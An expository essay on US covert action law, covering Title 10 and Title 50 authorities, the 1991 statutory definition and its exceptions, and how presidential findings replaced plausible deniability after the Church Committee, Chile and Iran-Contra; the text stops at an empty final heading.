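# Title 10, Title 50 and Presidential Findings for Covert Action

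## Two bodies of law for secret operations abroad

United States law divides the government's secret operations abroad into two groups. "Title 10" is shorthand for operations that the armed forces run under their own commanders. "Title 50" is shorthand for intelligence work and covert action. In a covert action, the government tries to influence events in another country while hiding its role. Before a covert action starts, the President must usually sign a written determination, called a finding, and notify Congress. Many secret military operations require neither, even when they involve much the same work on the ground.

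In May 2011 Leon Panetta, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said in PBS NewsHour's *CIA Chief Panetta* that the raid that killed Osama bin Laden was a "title 50" operation under his command, although Navy SEALs carried it out. His remark raises two questions about when the law treats an operation by uniformed troops as an intelligence operation and what changes when it does.

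### Two titles of the US Code

The United States Code arranges federal statutes by subject into titles. Title 10 covers the armed forces. It gives the Secretary of Defense control of the whole Defense Department, creates the combatant commands (the headquarters, such as European Command, that direct forces in the field), and lists the jobs of Special Operations Command, from raids and reconnaissance to psychological operations and work with foreign guerrillas. Title 50, "War and National Defense", covers a looser mix of subjects, including the CIA's basic powers, much of the law on the other intelligence agencies, and the rules on covert action, which are in the section titled *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*.

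"Title 10" and "Title 50" are imprecise names for legal powers. DeVine (2022), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, lists six things that people in the field may mean by them, including a chain of command, a source of money and a structure of congressional oversight, in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. Wall (2011), a former legal adviser to special operations forces, thinks four military lawyers could well give four different answers about what the terms mean, in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate*.

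The law professor Chesney (2012) points out in *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* that the military's legal power to fight al-Qaeda came from the authorization for the use of military force that Congress passed in 2001, or from the President's own constitutional power to defend the country, rather than from Title 10. The code's editors placed that authorization in Title 50, as a note to the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the statute with which Congress tried to limit military deployments. Taken literally, the Title 10/Title 50 shorthand would therefore make the war in Afghanistan a Title 50 operation.

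### The agencies and the committees

Authority for both kinds of operation starts with the President, who is commander in chief of the armed forces and head of the executive branch, which includes the intelligence agencies. Under the President, the Secretary of Defense runs the military, including Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the headquarters over Delta Force and SEAL Team Six. The CIA is a civilian agency outside the Defense Department. It collects intelligence from human sources and has usually been the agency that carries out covert action since the late 1940s.

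Two organizations straddle that line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is both an intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department. The Pentagon set up U.S. Cyber Command in 2009 for military operations in computer networks, but it shares the NSA's base at Fort Meade, and President Obama chose the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, to lead both. Some staff also worked for both. In 2012, Chesney described the training meant to help them keep their NSA work separate from their Cyber Command work, though the acts themselves could be identical.

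Congress oversees secret operations abroad through two sets of committees. The intelligence committees are the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. The defense committees are the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of each house. The two sets overlap. Some members sit on committees in both, and most of the intelligence budget is in a classified part of the defense appropriations bill. As Wall stresses, this gives the defense appropriators much of the real power over intelligence money.

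### From decision to action

The military begins operations under an execute order. Wall, drawing on Pentagon planning doctrine, explains that the President decides to begin military operations, the Secretary of Defense directs that the decision be carried out, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then issues the order. The chairman only transmits the order because he is not in the chain of command, which runs from the President to the Secretary, then to a combatant commander and down to the unit. A planning phase with its own orders normally comes before the execute order. One execute order can cover a long campaign. JSOC worked against al-Qaeda for years under a single order, with restrictions that varied by country.

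A covert action starts with a finding, in which the President must name every department or agency that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it. The direction then goes to the head of the lead agency, normally the CIA director, who passes it down inside the agency. The next section of the U.S. Code enforces this order by barring departments from spending anything on a covert action until the President has issued the finding.

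Executive Order 12333, which has governed the intelligence agencies since 1981, makes the CIA the normal lead agency for covert action. Another agency may conduct a covert action only if the President determines that that agency is more likely to achieve the objective. The order exempts the armed forces from this requirement during a declared war or a period covered by a presidential report to Congress under the War Powers Resolution.

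### The fifth function

A finding permits a particular action, but an agency also needs standing authority to act. The CIA gets its authority from the National Security Act of 1947, which gave the new agency a list of duties. Most were predictable, such as bringing together and evaluating intelligence, but the fifth was a catch-all. The encyclopedia article *Covert Operations* quotes it as directing the CIA to perform "such other functions and duties related to intelligence" as the National Security Council (NSC), the President's committee of senior officials, "may from time to time direct".

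Within months, the Truman administration interpreted those words to cover sabotage, propaganda and coups, though they mention none of these. When the NSC discussed a program of psychological warfare in November 1947, the secretaries of the three armed services wanted to keep the military out of it, according to State Department historians. In December the council gave the job to the CIA in a directive called NSC 4-A. The State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions* calls the agency a natural choice and gives another reason: the CIA controlled unvouchered funds, money it could spend without the usual accounting, so its operations ran little risk of exposure in Washington. NSC 4-A also established that covert action belonged to the executive branch alone.

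A second directive, NSC 10/2 of June 1948, widened the task to include sabotage, economic warfare and help for resistance movements, all planned so that the government could plausibly deny responsibility. The directive excluded "armed conflict by recognized military forces", according to the passage reproduced on the website Today in Civil Liberties History. Officials thus first divided secret work between the military and the CIA without a statute requiring them to do so.

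Later presidents used the same clause for everything from planted information to paramilitary war. That reading is open to doubt, since a coup does not fit easily under "related to intelligence." Chesney regards the question as closed, because Congress went along for decades and then passed laws that presuppose CIA covert action. This is a good argument about the law today but a weaker one about what Congress meant in 1947. A later version of the clause, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lets the President as well as the NSC give the direction.

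Because the clause does not require secrecy, it might also let the CIA run operations of the covert action type that the government would not deny once they came to light. The dispute over this "third way" lasted longer than the others, and Chesney's sources told him of intense disagreement about it inside the government.

### Covert and clandestine

Military doctrine distinguishes between "clandestine" and "covert" operations, though everyday English treats the words as synonyms. In a clandestine operation the government hides the operation itself, while in a covert one it hides who is behind it. DeVine's example of a covert operation is the 1953 overthrow of Iran's government, which the CIA organized. The coup was a public event, but Washington had to hide its role in it. DeVine's example of a clandestine operation is a team secretly watching a guarded site in hostile territory, which succeeds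 only if nobody learns that anyone was watching.

Some operations, including many cyber operations, are both clandestine and covert. As Wall points out, a covert action in law must aim to influence conditions abroad, so secrecy alone is not enough. An officer who recruits a source under a false name only to gather information is conducting a clandestine operation and needs no finding.

### Overlap between the titles

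Military and intelligence law have historically been less separate than people in Washington often suggest when they talk as if Title 10 were only for soldiers and Title 50 only for spies. The U.S. Congress' *National Security Act of 1947* (1947) created the CIA and also provided for a Secretary of Defense. Both sets of provisions were in Title 50 until Congress moved the military ones to Title 10, in 1956 and 1962.

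The Secretary of Defense holds powers under both titles, directing the armed forces under Title 10 and controlling the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency under Title 50. Executive Order 12333 also requires the Secretary to collect intelligence for the department's own needs and for the intelligence agencies as a whole. Wall concludes that the titles are "mutually supporting". CIA officers can use their Title 50 powers to support a military operation, and a military unit can assist a CIA operation. He would classify an activity by who assigned it, who directs it and who funds it, and would disregard how it looks from outside.

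The covert action rules also apply to agencies other than the CIA. The U.S. Code requires a presidential finding for covert action by any "departments, agencies, or entities" of the government. A President who gave such a task to JSOC would have to sign a finding, and the soldiers would work under written rules, either the CIA's or their own department's. A secret military operation needs no finding if it falls outside the definition of covert action or within one of its exceptions. The most important exception here is for traditional military activities.

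Some operations need both kinds of legal basis. Chesney's example is the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan. The fifth function gave the agency authority for covert action, but the agency was also killing people in what the government called a war. He argues that it probably also needed the 2001 authorization or the President's constitutional power for that, and he finds the 2001 authorization a fairly strong basis. He complains that lawyers who ask only "Title 10 or Title 50?" almost never raise the need for this second basis.

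### What follows from the label

At his 2006 Senate hearing for the post of CIA director, General Michael Hayden said that the military's work under Title 10 and the CIA's under Title 50 "may be indistinguishable to the naked eye". But they require different levels of approval. Only the President can approve a covert action. Chesney explains that for a military operation the government does not acknowledge, the Secretary of Defense's approval is enough if the operation prepares for open hostilities that are not yet imminent. If it supports hostilities already under way, the rules do not require even the Secretary's approval. As Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates reportedly insisted on high-level approval for lethal operations away from the battlefield, but this was a policy that a successor could drop.

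The chain of command also changes. When a finding puts the CIA in charge, its director stands between the President and any troops lent to the agency. Panetta, by then Secretary of Defense, said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary Panetta Media Availabilities on the One Year Anniversary* (2012) that under Title 50 the CIA "basically takes kind of operational control". Under an execute order, the CIA director is not in the chain of command.

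The label also determines which members of Congress learn of an operation, and when. The intelligence committees ordinarily receive notice of a covert action before it starts. According to DeVine, the Pentagon generally informs the Armed Services committees of its secret operations after they have begun, often in a briefing on a larger campaign. Jeffrey Smith, a former CIA general counsel, thought government lawyers naturally prefer Title 10 for this reason.

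Wall, who quotes him, denies that anything escapes Congress, because the Armed Services committees oversee everything the military does and special operations commanders brief them regularly. Chesney sees a growing set of operations, including killings in countries that have not consented, that may fall outside the rules on both approval and notice. They disagree less than it seems, since Wall is describing a practice and Chesney the lack of a duty, and Chesney accepts that the committees may already know a good deal. But commanders who brief by custom can stop, so Chesney has the stronger argument on that point. Congress has since put part of the matter into law by adding a category of "sensitive military operations" to Title 10, which includes lethal strikes outside declared war zones.

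Some officials have claimed that Title 50 also leaves the CIA freer than the military under international law. Press reports in 2010 and 2011 suggested that JSOC needed a host country's permission where the CIA did not, and that JSOC units might therefore sometimes prefer to work under the CIA's authority. Chesney rejects the claim as it applies to the laws of war, which bind the United States whichever agency acts and whether or not the government admits its role. He finds the question of other countries' sovereignty harder, because it remains uncertain when international law forbids one state to conduct covert action inside another.

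## What the law counts as covert action

An operation needs a presidential finding only if it meets the definition of covert action that Congress enacted in 1991. Section 3093(e) of Title 50 of the US Code defines covert action as an activity of the US government "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad", where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The definition excludes espionage, ordinary diplomacy and "traditional" military activities, among other activities.

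### Why Congress wrote a definition

Before 1991, officials worked with two definitions of covert action, and neither matched what the government did in practice. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, the first statute to require a finding, covered everything the CIA did abroad except activities intended solely to collect intelligence. Taken literally, this included many small acts that no President could sensibly approve one by one. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's report on a 1990 bill, executive branch officials read narrower language from later executive orders into the statute and made exceptions case by case. Congress knew about some of this and accepted it. The committee thought that by 1990 neither branch was sure which activities counted as covert action.

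The 1974 law also covered only the CIA. In 1981, Executive Order 12333 required findings for "special activities", its euphemism for covert action, by any agency. But an executive order has weaker status than a law, and the committee believed that this had given officials an opportunity for abuse. In the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The National Security Council ran the sales. The new law would also cover the council, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported when the House passed the bill by 419 votes to 4.

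That was Congress's second attempt, after President George H. W. Bush vetoed the 1990 bill, partly over a clause on requests to foreign governments and private citizens (Cumming, 2009). House and Senate negotiators explained the final text in a joint statement of July 1991 (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2024). They meant the definition to clarify earlier understandings without changing which activities counted as covert action. The statement and the Senate Intelligence Committee's reports are not law, but they contain most of the detail on what the words mean.

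### The elements

The activity must be one "of the United States Government", and lawyers have to examine each agency's part separately. The conferees noted that the CIA's untraceable support for a military operation needs a finding even if the operation itself does not. Foreigners and private citizens can also carry out an American covert action. In its June 1991 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee counted them as acting for the United States if they took direction and assistance from the Americans running the operation, or received significant money or equipment for it. That passage explained a phrase about third parties under US control, which was in the committee's bill but is not in the final text. A finding must still state whether the President expects to use third parties in a significant way.

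The activity must also aim to influence conditions abroad, and the committee wanted this read broadly. It dropped the executive order's requirement that the activity support "national foreign policy objectives abroad", because almost any secret operation does that and because earlier administrations had tried to distinguish defense policy from foreign policy. The test is the operation's intent, so an attempt to swing an election counts as covert action even if it fails, and a spying operation that accidentally brings down a minister does not.

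Finally, the government must intend to hide its role. According to the committee's 1991 report, an operation is judged by the government's intent at "the time it is undertaken", so one that reaches the newspapers a week later is still covert action and still needed a finding before it began. Since 2014 the statute has required the President to prepare a written plan for responding to leaks about each type of activity used in a covert action.

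A clandestine operation that the government is willing to acknowledge afterwards, such as the secret military deployment in the committee's 1990 report, falls outside the definition even if nobody notices it. So does an operation in which the government lies about what it is doing, provided it acknowledges its role. According to the conferees, an acknowledged activity that misleads an adversary about American military capabilities is not covert action, and neither is an acknowledged effort to sway foreign opinion, even if its specific objectives stay secret.

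The test depends on intent, so officials can apply it before they act, when they need to know whether to ask for a finding. But outsiders can rarely check the answer, because the best evidence of intent is usually what officials wrote down, and they may not have written anything.

### The exceptions

The exception for spying covers activities "the primary purpose of which is to acquire intelligence". This test replaced the sole-purpose rule of 1974, which the committee believed neither the CIA nor Congress had ever really applied. For example, both had treated the CIA's dealings with friendly foreign services as intelligence collection, even when those dealings had other incidental results. The committee added that it was not offering a way to design operations to avoid the finding requirement.

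Several of the other exceptions cover only "traditional" activities, by which the committee meant customary ones. An operation does not need an exact precedent, but it must serve the usual purpose of that type of activity. For counterintelligence, that purpose is protection against foreign spies, saboteurs, assassins and terrorists, and the usual methods include running double agents and exposing the enemy's.

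Feeding false information to a hostile service can also change what its government does. In 1990 the committee would have denied the counterintelligence exemption to deceptions that "could have a significant effect" on a foreign power's policies beyond the ordinary objectives of counterintelligence. By 1991 the committee and the conferees accepted that such work might substantially influence foreign military plans, but they still denied the exemption to operations undertaken to bring about major changes in another country's policies or to provoke a significant reaction. The test had moved from likely effects to purpose, which gives the agencies more room. The conferees also declared that none of the counterintelligence work the Pentagon had reported to the committees was covert action.

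The same subsection exempts operational security, such as camouflage or misleading radio traffic that conceals maneuvers. In 1990 the committee warned that deception aimed mainly at changing a foreign government's perceptions to serve wider policy goals would fall outside this exception. Its 1991 report repeats the examples but omits the warning. The subsection also exempts administrative activities, so the CIA can pay and house its officers abroad without a finding, even if those officers could conduct covert action.

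Traditional diplomacy includes passing messages and negotiating, sometimes through private citizens. The committee excluded the secret arms sales to Iran, which some officials had called diplomacy, because the sales involved means such as financial transactions. Traditional law enforcement includes the FBI's work in catching fugitives abroad and American help in destroying drug crops or supplies with the host country's consent. The exception would not cover a US police agency secretly disrupting a criminal network in another country without that country's consent and by means the law does not authorize.

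"Routine support" lets one agency help another with traditional diplomatic, military or law enforcement work, or with its other overt activities abroad. The CIA may lend diplomats a safe house for a meeting, or lend a law enforcement agency equipment and train its agents to use it. The CIA may not run its own influence operation alongside that work and call it support. The committee did not want the phrase to become a "backdoor" for covert action.

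### A newspaper and a spy

Suppose the CIA secretly pays a foreign newspaper to back one party in an election. The committee listed propaganda and election support among the activities officials had generally understood to be covert action, and no exception applies. If the US embassy openly gives the paper a grant, the grant needs no finding, even if the embassy conceals its hope that the paper will damage the government. If the CIA buys the paper mainly to give its officers cover jobs while they recruit sources, the exception for intelligence collection should apply, as long as the paper's politics are incidental.

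Cumming cites press reports from 2008 that the Pentagon was paying contractors in Iraq to produce news stories that would "engage and inspire" Iraqis to support American objectives and their own government. It was unclear whether readers could trace the stories to coalition forces. Any story that hid its sponsor would meet the basic definition of covert action and would require a finding unless it qualified as a traditional military activity or routine support for one.

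A spy presents a harder case. An official in a foreign defense ministry might sell documents to the CIA and also write assessments for his own minister, and his handlers' questions may shape those assessments. The sole-purpose rule might have required a finding if the CIA welcomed this effect, but the primary-purpose test does not. If the handlers start telling him what to recommend, they are using him to influence his government. Whether that requires a finding depends on whether influence has become the main purpose, or on whether lawyers treat the new instructions as a separate activity. The statute has no rule for deciding either question. Purpose is even harder to weigh for computer code that can both copy and destroy a network's files.

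### Iranian arms for Bosnia

In April 1994 Croatia's president, Franjo Tudjman, asked how the US government would react if Croatia again let arms cross its territory to the Bosnian government. US officials knew that most of the arms would come from Iran and that the shipments would violate a United Nations embargo that the United States had voted for. With President Clinton's approval, Ambassador Peter Galbraith told Tudjman that he had "no instructions", and the shipments went ahead.

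The fullest account is in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Actions Regarding Iranian and Other Arms Transfers to the Bosnian Army* (1996). Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, told the committee that the reply was intended to have this result. Officials gave Galbraith his orders by telephone, avoided written records and left the CIA and the Pentagon out of the decision. The policy thus had a military aim abroad and a hidden American role. The remaining dispute was whether declining to object was an "activity" of the US government at all and, if so, whether it was just diplomacy.

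Executive branch lawyers argued that encouraging another country is not covert action unless the United States also assists, directs or takes part in what that country does. The statute's history supports their argument, because the vetoed 1990 bill would have made it covert action merely to ask a foreign government to conduct one, and Congress removed that language to get the President's signature. A speaker at a 1996 Senate Intelligence Committee hearing inferred from the rule that findings must disclose the use of third parties that such encouragement does count. But that rule applies only once the United States has a covert action of its own. In a Senate speech published by GovInfo, a defender of the policy added that a refusal would have meant demanding that other countries keep arms from the Bosnians.

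The argument that the "no instructions" policy was covert action rests on what the diplomats added to it. Galbraith advised Tudjman to note what he had not said, and a second envoy, Charles Redman, told Tudjman that Washington did not want to have to say no. Some months earlier, a senior US official in Croatia had suggested letting the Croatians know that the United States would look the other way. The CIA answered that any part of such a plan disguised to hide US involvement would be covert action. The Senate Intelligence Committee itself concluded that the policy "was not traditional diplomatic activity". The exception for such activity would therefore not apply, but the policy would still have to meet the basic definition of covert action.

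The inquiries reached different conclusions. After an investigation by the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, the White House counsel concluded that no US action had been covert action. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence also found none. A House select subcommittee believed there might have been an unauthorized covert action and asked the Justice Department to examine its legality, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Closer U.S. Role Seen on Bosnia-Iran Arms Pipeline*. The newspaper reported that the Senate report criticized the policy but not its legality. The Republican-controlled subcommittee also wanted a criminal investigation into whether diplomats had lied under oath. Its Democratic members dismissed this as partisan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Calls for Perjury Probe of Clinton Aides*.

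The executive's lawyers have the better argument, based on the statute's wording, that the reply alone was not covert action, since the United States supplied nothing and Croatia and Iran acted for their own reasons. The envoys' hints came closer to covert action, and a later proposal by Richard Holbrooke, an assistant secretary of state, came closer still. *The Secret Debate on Bosnia*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that in September 1994 he suggested encouraging other countries to arm Bosnia, and that State Department lawyers looked for ways to do it without notifying Congress of a covert action. Lake and the Secretary of State rejected the idea. Holbrooke later told senators, "There never was a covert action. We never considered one," according to the Associated Press' *US Negotiator Justifies Arms Bosnia Decision*. The Senate committee, however, found that the CIA and the Pentagon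 had prepared covert options in the summer and fall of 1994.

Whether an act counts as covert action can depend on its motive. In a smaller episode, in September 1995, Americans inspected rockets that Croatia had seized on their way to Bosnia. Holbrooke testified that the Croatians feared the rockets had chemical warheads. An inspection for that reason would have raised no difficulty, but one meant to get the rockets moving again might have been covert action. The committee could not establish whether the Americans had used the inspection to encourage the arms flow.

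### Who applies the definition

The 1991 text settled that the rules bind every agency, but the executive branch still decides first what counts as "primary", "traditional" or "routine". The safeguards apply only if it decides that an activity is covert action. In 1994 the officials behind the "no instructions" reply did not consider it covert action, so they felt no legal obligation to keep records, consult lawyers or use a formal decision process. The Senate Intelligence Committee found their deliberations much more orderly in 1995, when they were considering options labeled covert action.

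Presidents have guarded this discretion. Cumming notes that when Bush signed the 1991 law, he called the definition unnecessary and said he would keep in mind the historic missions of the armed forces when judging military activities. Government lawyers sometimes leave the question open. Chesney cites a press report that in 2010 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel drafted an opinion that avoided deciding whether computer attacks outside battle zones were covert.

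Since 2010, agencies have had to give the congressional intelligence committees, on request, the legal basis for a covert action, subject to the protection of sensitive sources and methods. This requirement does not expressly cover a legal opinion concluding that an activity is not covert action.

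## The President's signed finding and the end of plausible deniability

Once officials accept that an operation is covert action, the President has to approve it in a finding. Since 1991 the finding has had to be in writing, normally before the operation starts. Congress developed this requirement over seventeen years because presidents had been able to order or allow secret operations without leaving proof of it.

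### Deniability for the country and for the President

The practice Congress wanted to curb goes back to NSC 10/2, the 1948 directive that widened the CIA's secret work. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* reproduces its definition of a covert operation. Planners had to hide American responsibility from outsiders and make sure that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". This protected the country, because if a sabotage operation in Eastern Europe went wrong, Washington could tell Moscow that it knew nothing about it. The definition did not require anyone to hide the operation from the President.

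Approval of covert operations was loose. At the end of Truman's presidency, only the CIA director and the President could order or stop one. From 1955, President Eisenhower had representatives of the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon review the larger proposals. They became known as the Special Group. Until 1963 the CIA director decided which of the agency's projects the group would see. The CIA then adopted informal criteria, such as risk, political sensitivity and cost. The group, renamed the 303 Committee in 1964, approved 163 covert actions under Kennedy and 142 under Johnson up to February 1967. But according to a 1976 Senate estimate cited by the State Department, the group, its predecessors and its successors had individually considered only 14 percent of the several thousand projects the CIA had undertaken since 1961.

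In 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee, a select committee led by Frank Church of Idaho, to investigate the intelligence agencies, including their abuses at home. According to the National Security Archive, the Ford White House pressed the committee hard to withhold its first major report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975). The report found that officials had extended deniability to protect the President as well as the country. The Special Group and its successors served as "circuit breakers" that kept covert action out of the Oval Office. Officials spoke to presidents in euphemisms, and a president could reply in kind. Some officials told their superiors too little, so that those superiors could honestly deny knowing.

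Congress designed the finding to end deniability for the President, which deceives foreign governments, the public and the people in Washington who are supposed to hold him to account. It has not tried to stop the United States from denying its role to foreign governments and the public, since covert action depends on that deniability.

### What the assassination inquiry could not establish

The Church Committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses. It found that American officials had plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba, the first prime minister of the Congo, and that neither plot succeeded. It could not determine whether any president had approved either plot.

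At a National Security Council meeting in August 1960, Eisenhower expressed strong concern about Lumumba. Robert Johnson, a staff member, testified that he had understood the President to order an assassination. Others who attended the council's meetings that summer did not remember such an order, and the records are inconclusive. Eight days later Allen Dulles, the CIA director, cabled the agency's station in the Congo that "in high quarters" Lumumba's removal was "an urgent and prime objective". The words could have meant removal from office, but Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, took them as a roundabout way of saying that the President wanted Lumumba killed. The CIA sent poison to the Congo, but nobody gave it to Lumumba, and his Congolese enemies killed him in January 1961. The senators thought the evidence permitted "a reasonable inference" that Eisenhower had authorized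 the plot, but they declined to find that he had.

The Castro plots, which ran from 1960 to 1965, left even less evidence. Bissell and a colleague said they had told Dulles "circumlocutiously" about a scheme to use American gangsters. Bissell supposed that Dulles had then told Eisenhower and Kennedy in the same way. Richard Helms, Bissell's successor, testified that plausible denial forbade a CIA director to do that. William Harvey, who took over the gangster plot, believed it was "completely authorized at every appropriate level", but did not know firsthand who had authorized it, when, or in what words.

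Much of the dispute was over what certain phrases meant. John McCone, who followed Dulles as director, wrote in 1967 that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" had meant replacing the Cuban government. Helms had taken the same phrases as permission to kill. When a senator compared them to Henry II's complaint about Thomas Becket, Helms agreed that a CIA director might take such a remark as presidential authority. He added that he and his colleagues felt they "were hired out to keep those things out of the oval office".

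Either presidents had given orders and plausible deniability had hidden them, or CIA officers had tried to kill foreign leaders without authority. TIME's *Plots Written in Disappearing Ink* took its title from the Church Committee's failure to choose between these explanations. Some of the uncertainty arose because Dulles and the three presidents were dead and the surviving witnesses had reasons to attribute the decision to someone else. But the committee also blamed a system of command that it considered "inherently ambiguous", and held that the presidents should have known about the plots whether or not anyone had told them.

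### Chile and the Hughes-Ryan Amendment

There was no doubt that the President had ordered action in Chile. On September 15, 1970, Richard Nixon told Helms, by then CIA director, to keep Salvador Allende, the winner of Chile's presidential election, from taking office. He also told the CIA not to consult the 40 Committee, the renamed 303 Committee. Helms said that if he ever carried "a marshall's baton" out of the Oval Office, it was that day.

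The order set almost no limits. The CIA encouraged Chilean officers who wanted a coup and saw General René Schneider, the army commander, as an obstacle because he opposed military intervention in politics. Mid-level CIA officers had machine guns delivered to some of the plotters without asking even the official in charge of the program. On October 22, a group that the CIA had stopped actively supporting shot Schneider while trying to kidnap him, and he died three days later. The Church Committee found no evidence that any American had planned his death. It also received contradictory testimony on when the operation ended, a question that a signed order with stated limits would have settled. Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's covert operations, testified that the effort "was never really ended", but Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, regarded the separate channel between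 the CIA and the White House as closed after October 15.

After Allende took office, the CIA kept paying opposition parties and newspapers until the military overthrew him in September 1973. A year later Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* disclosed secret congressional testimony about this spending. Within months Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan attached their amendment to the foreign aid bill that President Ford signed on December 30, 1974. Cumming attributes the amendment to revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia "and other intelligence activities", without naming Chile. The timing points to Chile as the immediate cause, though the secret war in Laos had also angered Congress. The best evidence in favor of the amendment came almost a year after it passed, in the assassination report.

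The amendment barred the CIA from spending money on operations abroad, other than pure intelligence gathering, "unless and until the President finds" that each operation is important to national security. It also required a report to Congress. The text does not require the finding to be written or signed, though later accounts often say it does. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), a report on an unsuccessful forerunner of the 1991 law, lists the lack of an explicit rule on written findings among the defects of the law then in force. Cumming also says that Congress first required written findings in 1991. His date of 1980 for the end of the amendment is less reliable. Congress changed the amendment's reporting rules that year, but the 1988 bill still contained a clause to repeal the amendment.

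The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 changed the CIA's legal position even though it did not require the President's finding to be in writing. Helms had inferred from the pressure on him to get rid of Castro that he was authorized to have him killed. After the amendment, an officer who acted on such an inference would also be spending money unlawfully, unless the President had made the decision himself.

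### Three approvals for the Iran arms sales

The Iran-Contra affair exposed the weakness of an unwritten finding. In the summer of 1985, Israel offered to send Iran American-made missiles from its own stocks, which the United States would replace. Officials hoped Iran would then secure the release of Americans held hostage in Lebanon. Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, testified that President Reagan approved this orally in August. Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, testified that the President had not approved the first shipment in advance. Reagan told the Tower Commission, which he had appointed to investigate, that he had approved it, then that he had not, and finally that he could not remember.

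Defenders of the sale could argue that an oral approval, if Reagan gave one, was a valid finding, because the statute did not require findings to be in writing, although Reagan's own directive of January 1985 did. Regan told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, when questioned, that he did not know of the directive then in force.

In November 1985 an airline owned by the CIA carried more missiles to Iran. John McMahon, the agency's deputy director, found out afterwards and insisted on a finding. Stanley Sporkin, its general counsel, drafted one ratifying what officials had already done and directing the agency not to tell Congress. John Poindexter, who had just replaced McFarlane, testified that Reagan signed it on December 5. He also testified that he tore up the signed copy in November 1986, as the affair was becoming public, because it described a straightforward trade of arms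 for hostages and would embarrass the President. Investigators had to reconstruct its contents from drafts and testimony.

Reagan signed another finding on January 17, 1986, this time covering future activity. It authorized the CIA to supply arms to Iran and again ordered the agency not to tell Congress. Poindexter briefed the President aloud from a covering memorandum and noted on it that he had done so. Congress heard nothing about the finding for nearly ten months. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Reagan and his advisers knew that Congress had restricted open arms sales to Iran and used the CIA's general powers to get around those restrictions.

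Poindexter also let a subordinate, Oliver North, send profits from the arms sales to the rebels in Nicaragua. Poindexter testified that he deliberately did not ask Reagan about this, so that the President would have "future deniability". Reagan had signed a finding for the sales, but officials still used plausible deniability for the diversion of profits, the part most likely to cause trouble.

### What the 1991 law changed

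Reagan reacted in 1987 with a directive, NSDD 286, that required written findings and banned retroactive ones. Congress wanted the rules in a statute, because a later president could change or cancel the directive without warning. The House did not vote on the Senate's 1988 bill, and President Bush vetoed the next attempt in 1990. Congress nevertheless took the 1991 law's conditions for a valid finding almost word for word from the 1988 bill, so the Senate's report on that bill is a good guide to their purpose.

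The requirement that a finding be in writing addresses the dispute over August 1985. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained it as a way to stop a subordinate from claiming an oral order based on his own "undocumented assertion". The requirement therefore protects a president from such claims, but it also documents his own responsibility. If an emergency leaves no time to draft a finding, officials must make a written record of the President's decision when he makes it and turn that record into a finding within 48 hours. In 1987, the Senate committee had asked the White House for a stricter rule under which the finding would also explain why the President had first acted orally, but the law does not require that explanation.

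Under the U.S. Code, a finding may not authorize "any aspect" of a covert action that has already occurred, apart from that emergency exception. Sporkin's draft had borrowed from commercial law the idea that a company can ratify a deal its agent made without permission. The congressional committees that investigated Iran-Contra rejected the comparison because a finding exists to make the President decide before the action takes place. The CIA may still plan an operation and gather intelligence on whether it is feasible before he signs. The chairman of each intelligence committee must also receive a signed copy, so if the President complies, two copies would remain in Congress even if an aide destroyed the White House's.

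Israel and a group of private arms dealers had done much of the work in the Iran affair, while National Security Council staff directed it. Findings must therefore identify every agency with a significant role. Under the 1988 report, refueling an aircraft is not significant if the agency routinely does this for others, but unusual help is, even if only a few employees give it. The rule on outsiders is weaker, because a finding must state whether the President expects foreign governments or private parties to play a significant part but need not identify them. A president can therefore approve the use of intermediaries without learning from the document who they are. The Senate committee had originally asked the President to name or describe them when he reported a finding.

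A finding also may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute. The 1988 report says this rule does not cover laws that, by their own terms, apply only to some other program. A limit on the Defense Department's overt arms transfers, for example, would not apply to a covert CIA transfer, even if the CIA got the weapons from the Defense Department. Some criminal laws might not apply to CIA officers either, because they would lack the intent the offense requires. The Justice Department took that view of the Neutrality Act, which forbids private military expeditions against countries at peace with the United States.

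On this reading, the rule against breaking statutes might not have stopped the January 1986 finding, although the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence condemned it for evading the arms laws. The committee expected that promptly notifying Congress would deal with such cases. The rule also does not mention treaties or other international law.

Section 3094(c) bars spending on covert action without a finding. The 1974 version of this bar covered only the CIA, but the current one applies to money "appropriated for, or otherwise available to," any part of the government, and it forbids officials to direct such spending as well as to do it. The phrase "otherwise available" can cover money that Congress never appropriated, such as the profits from the Iran arms sales. It might not cover money that a foreign government or a private donor spends directly at an American official's request. The President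 would still need a finding if that activity counted as an American covert action, but the spending bar would not help to enforce the requirement.

Hughes-Ryan required the President to find only that an operation was important to national security. He must now also determine that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives". This gives him an incentive to ask what the operation is for, although the objectives need not be public and he still judges what is necessary.

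### Lawyers and the drafting of findings

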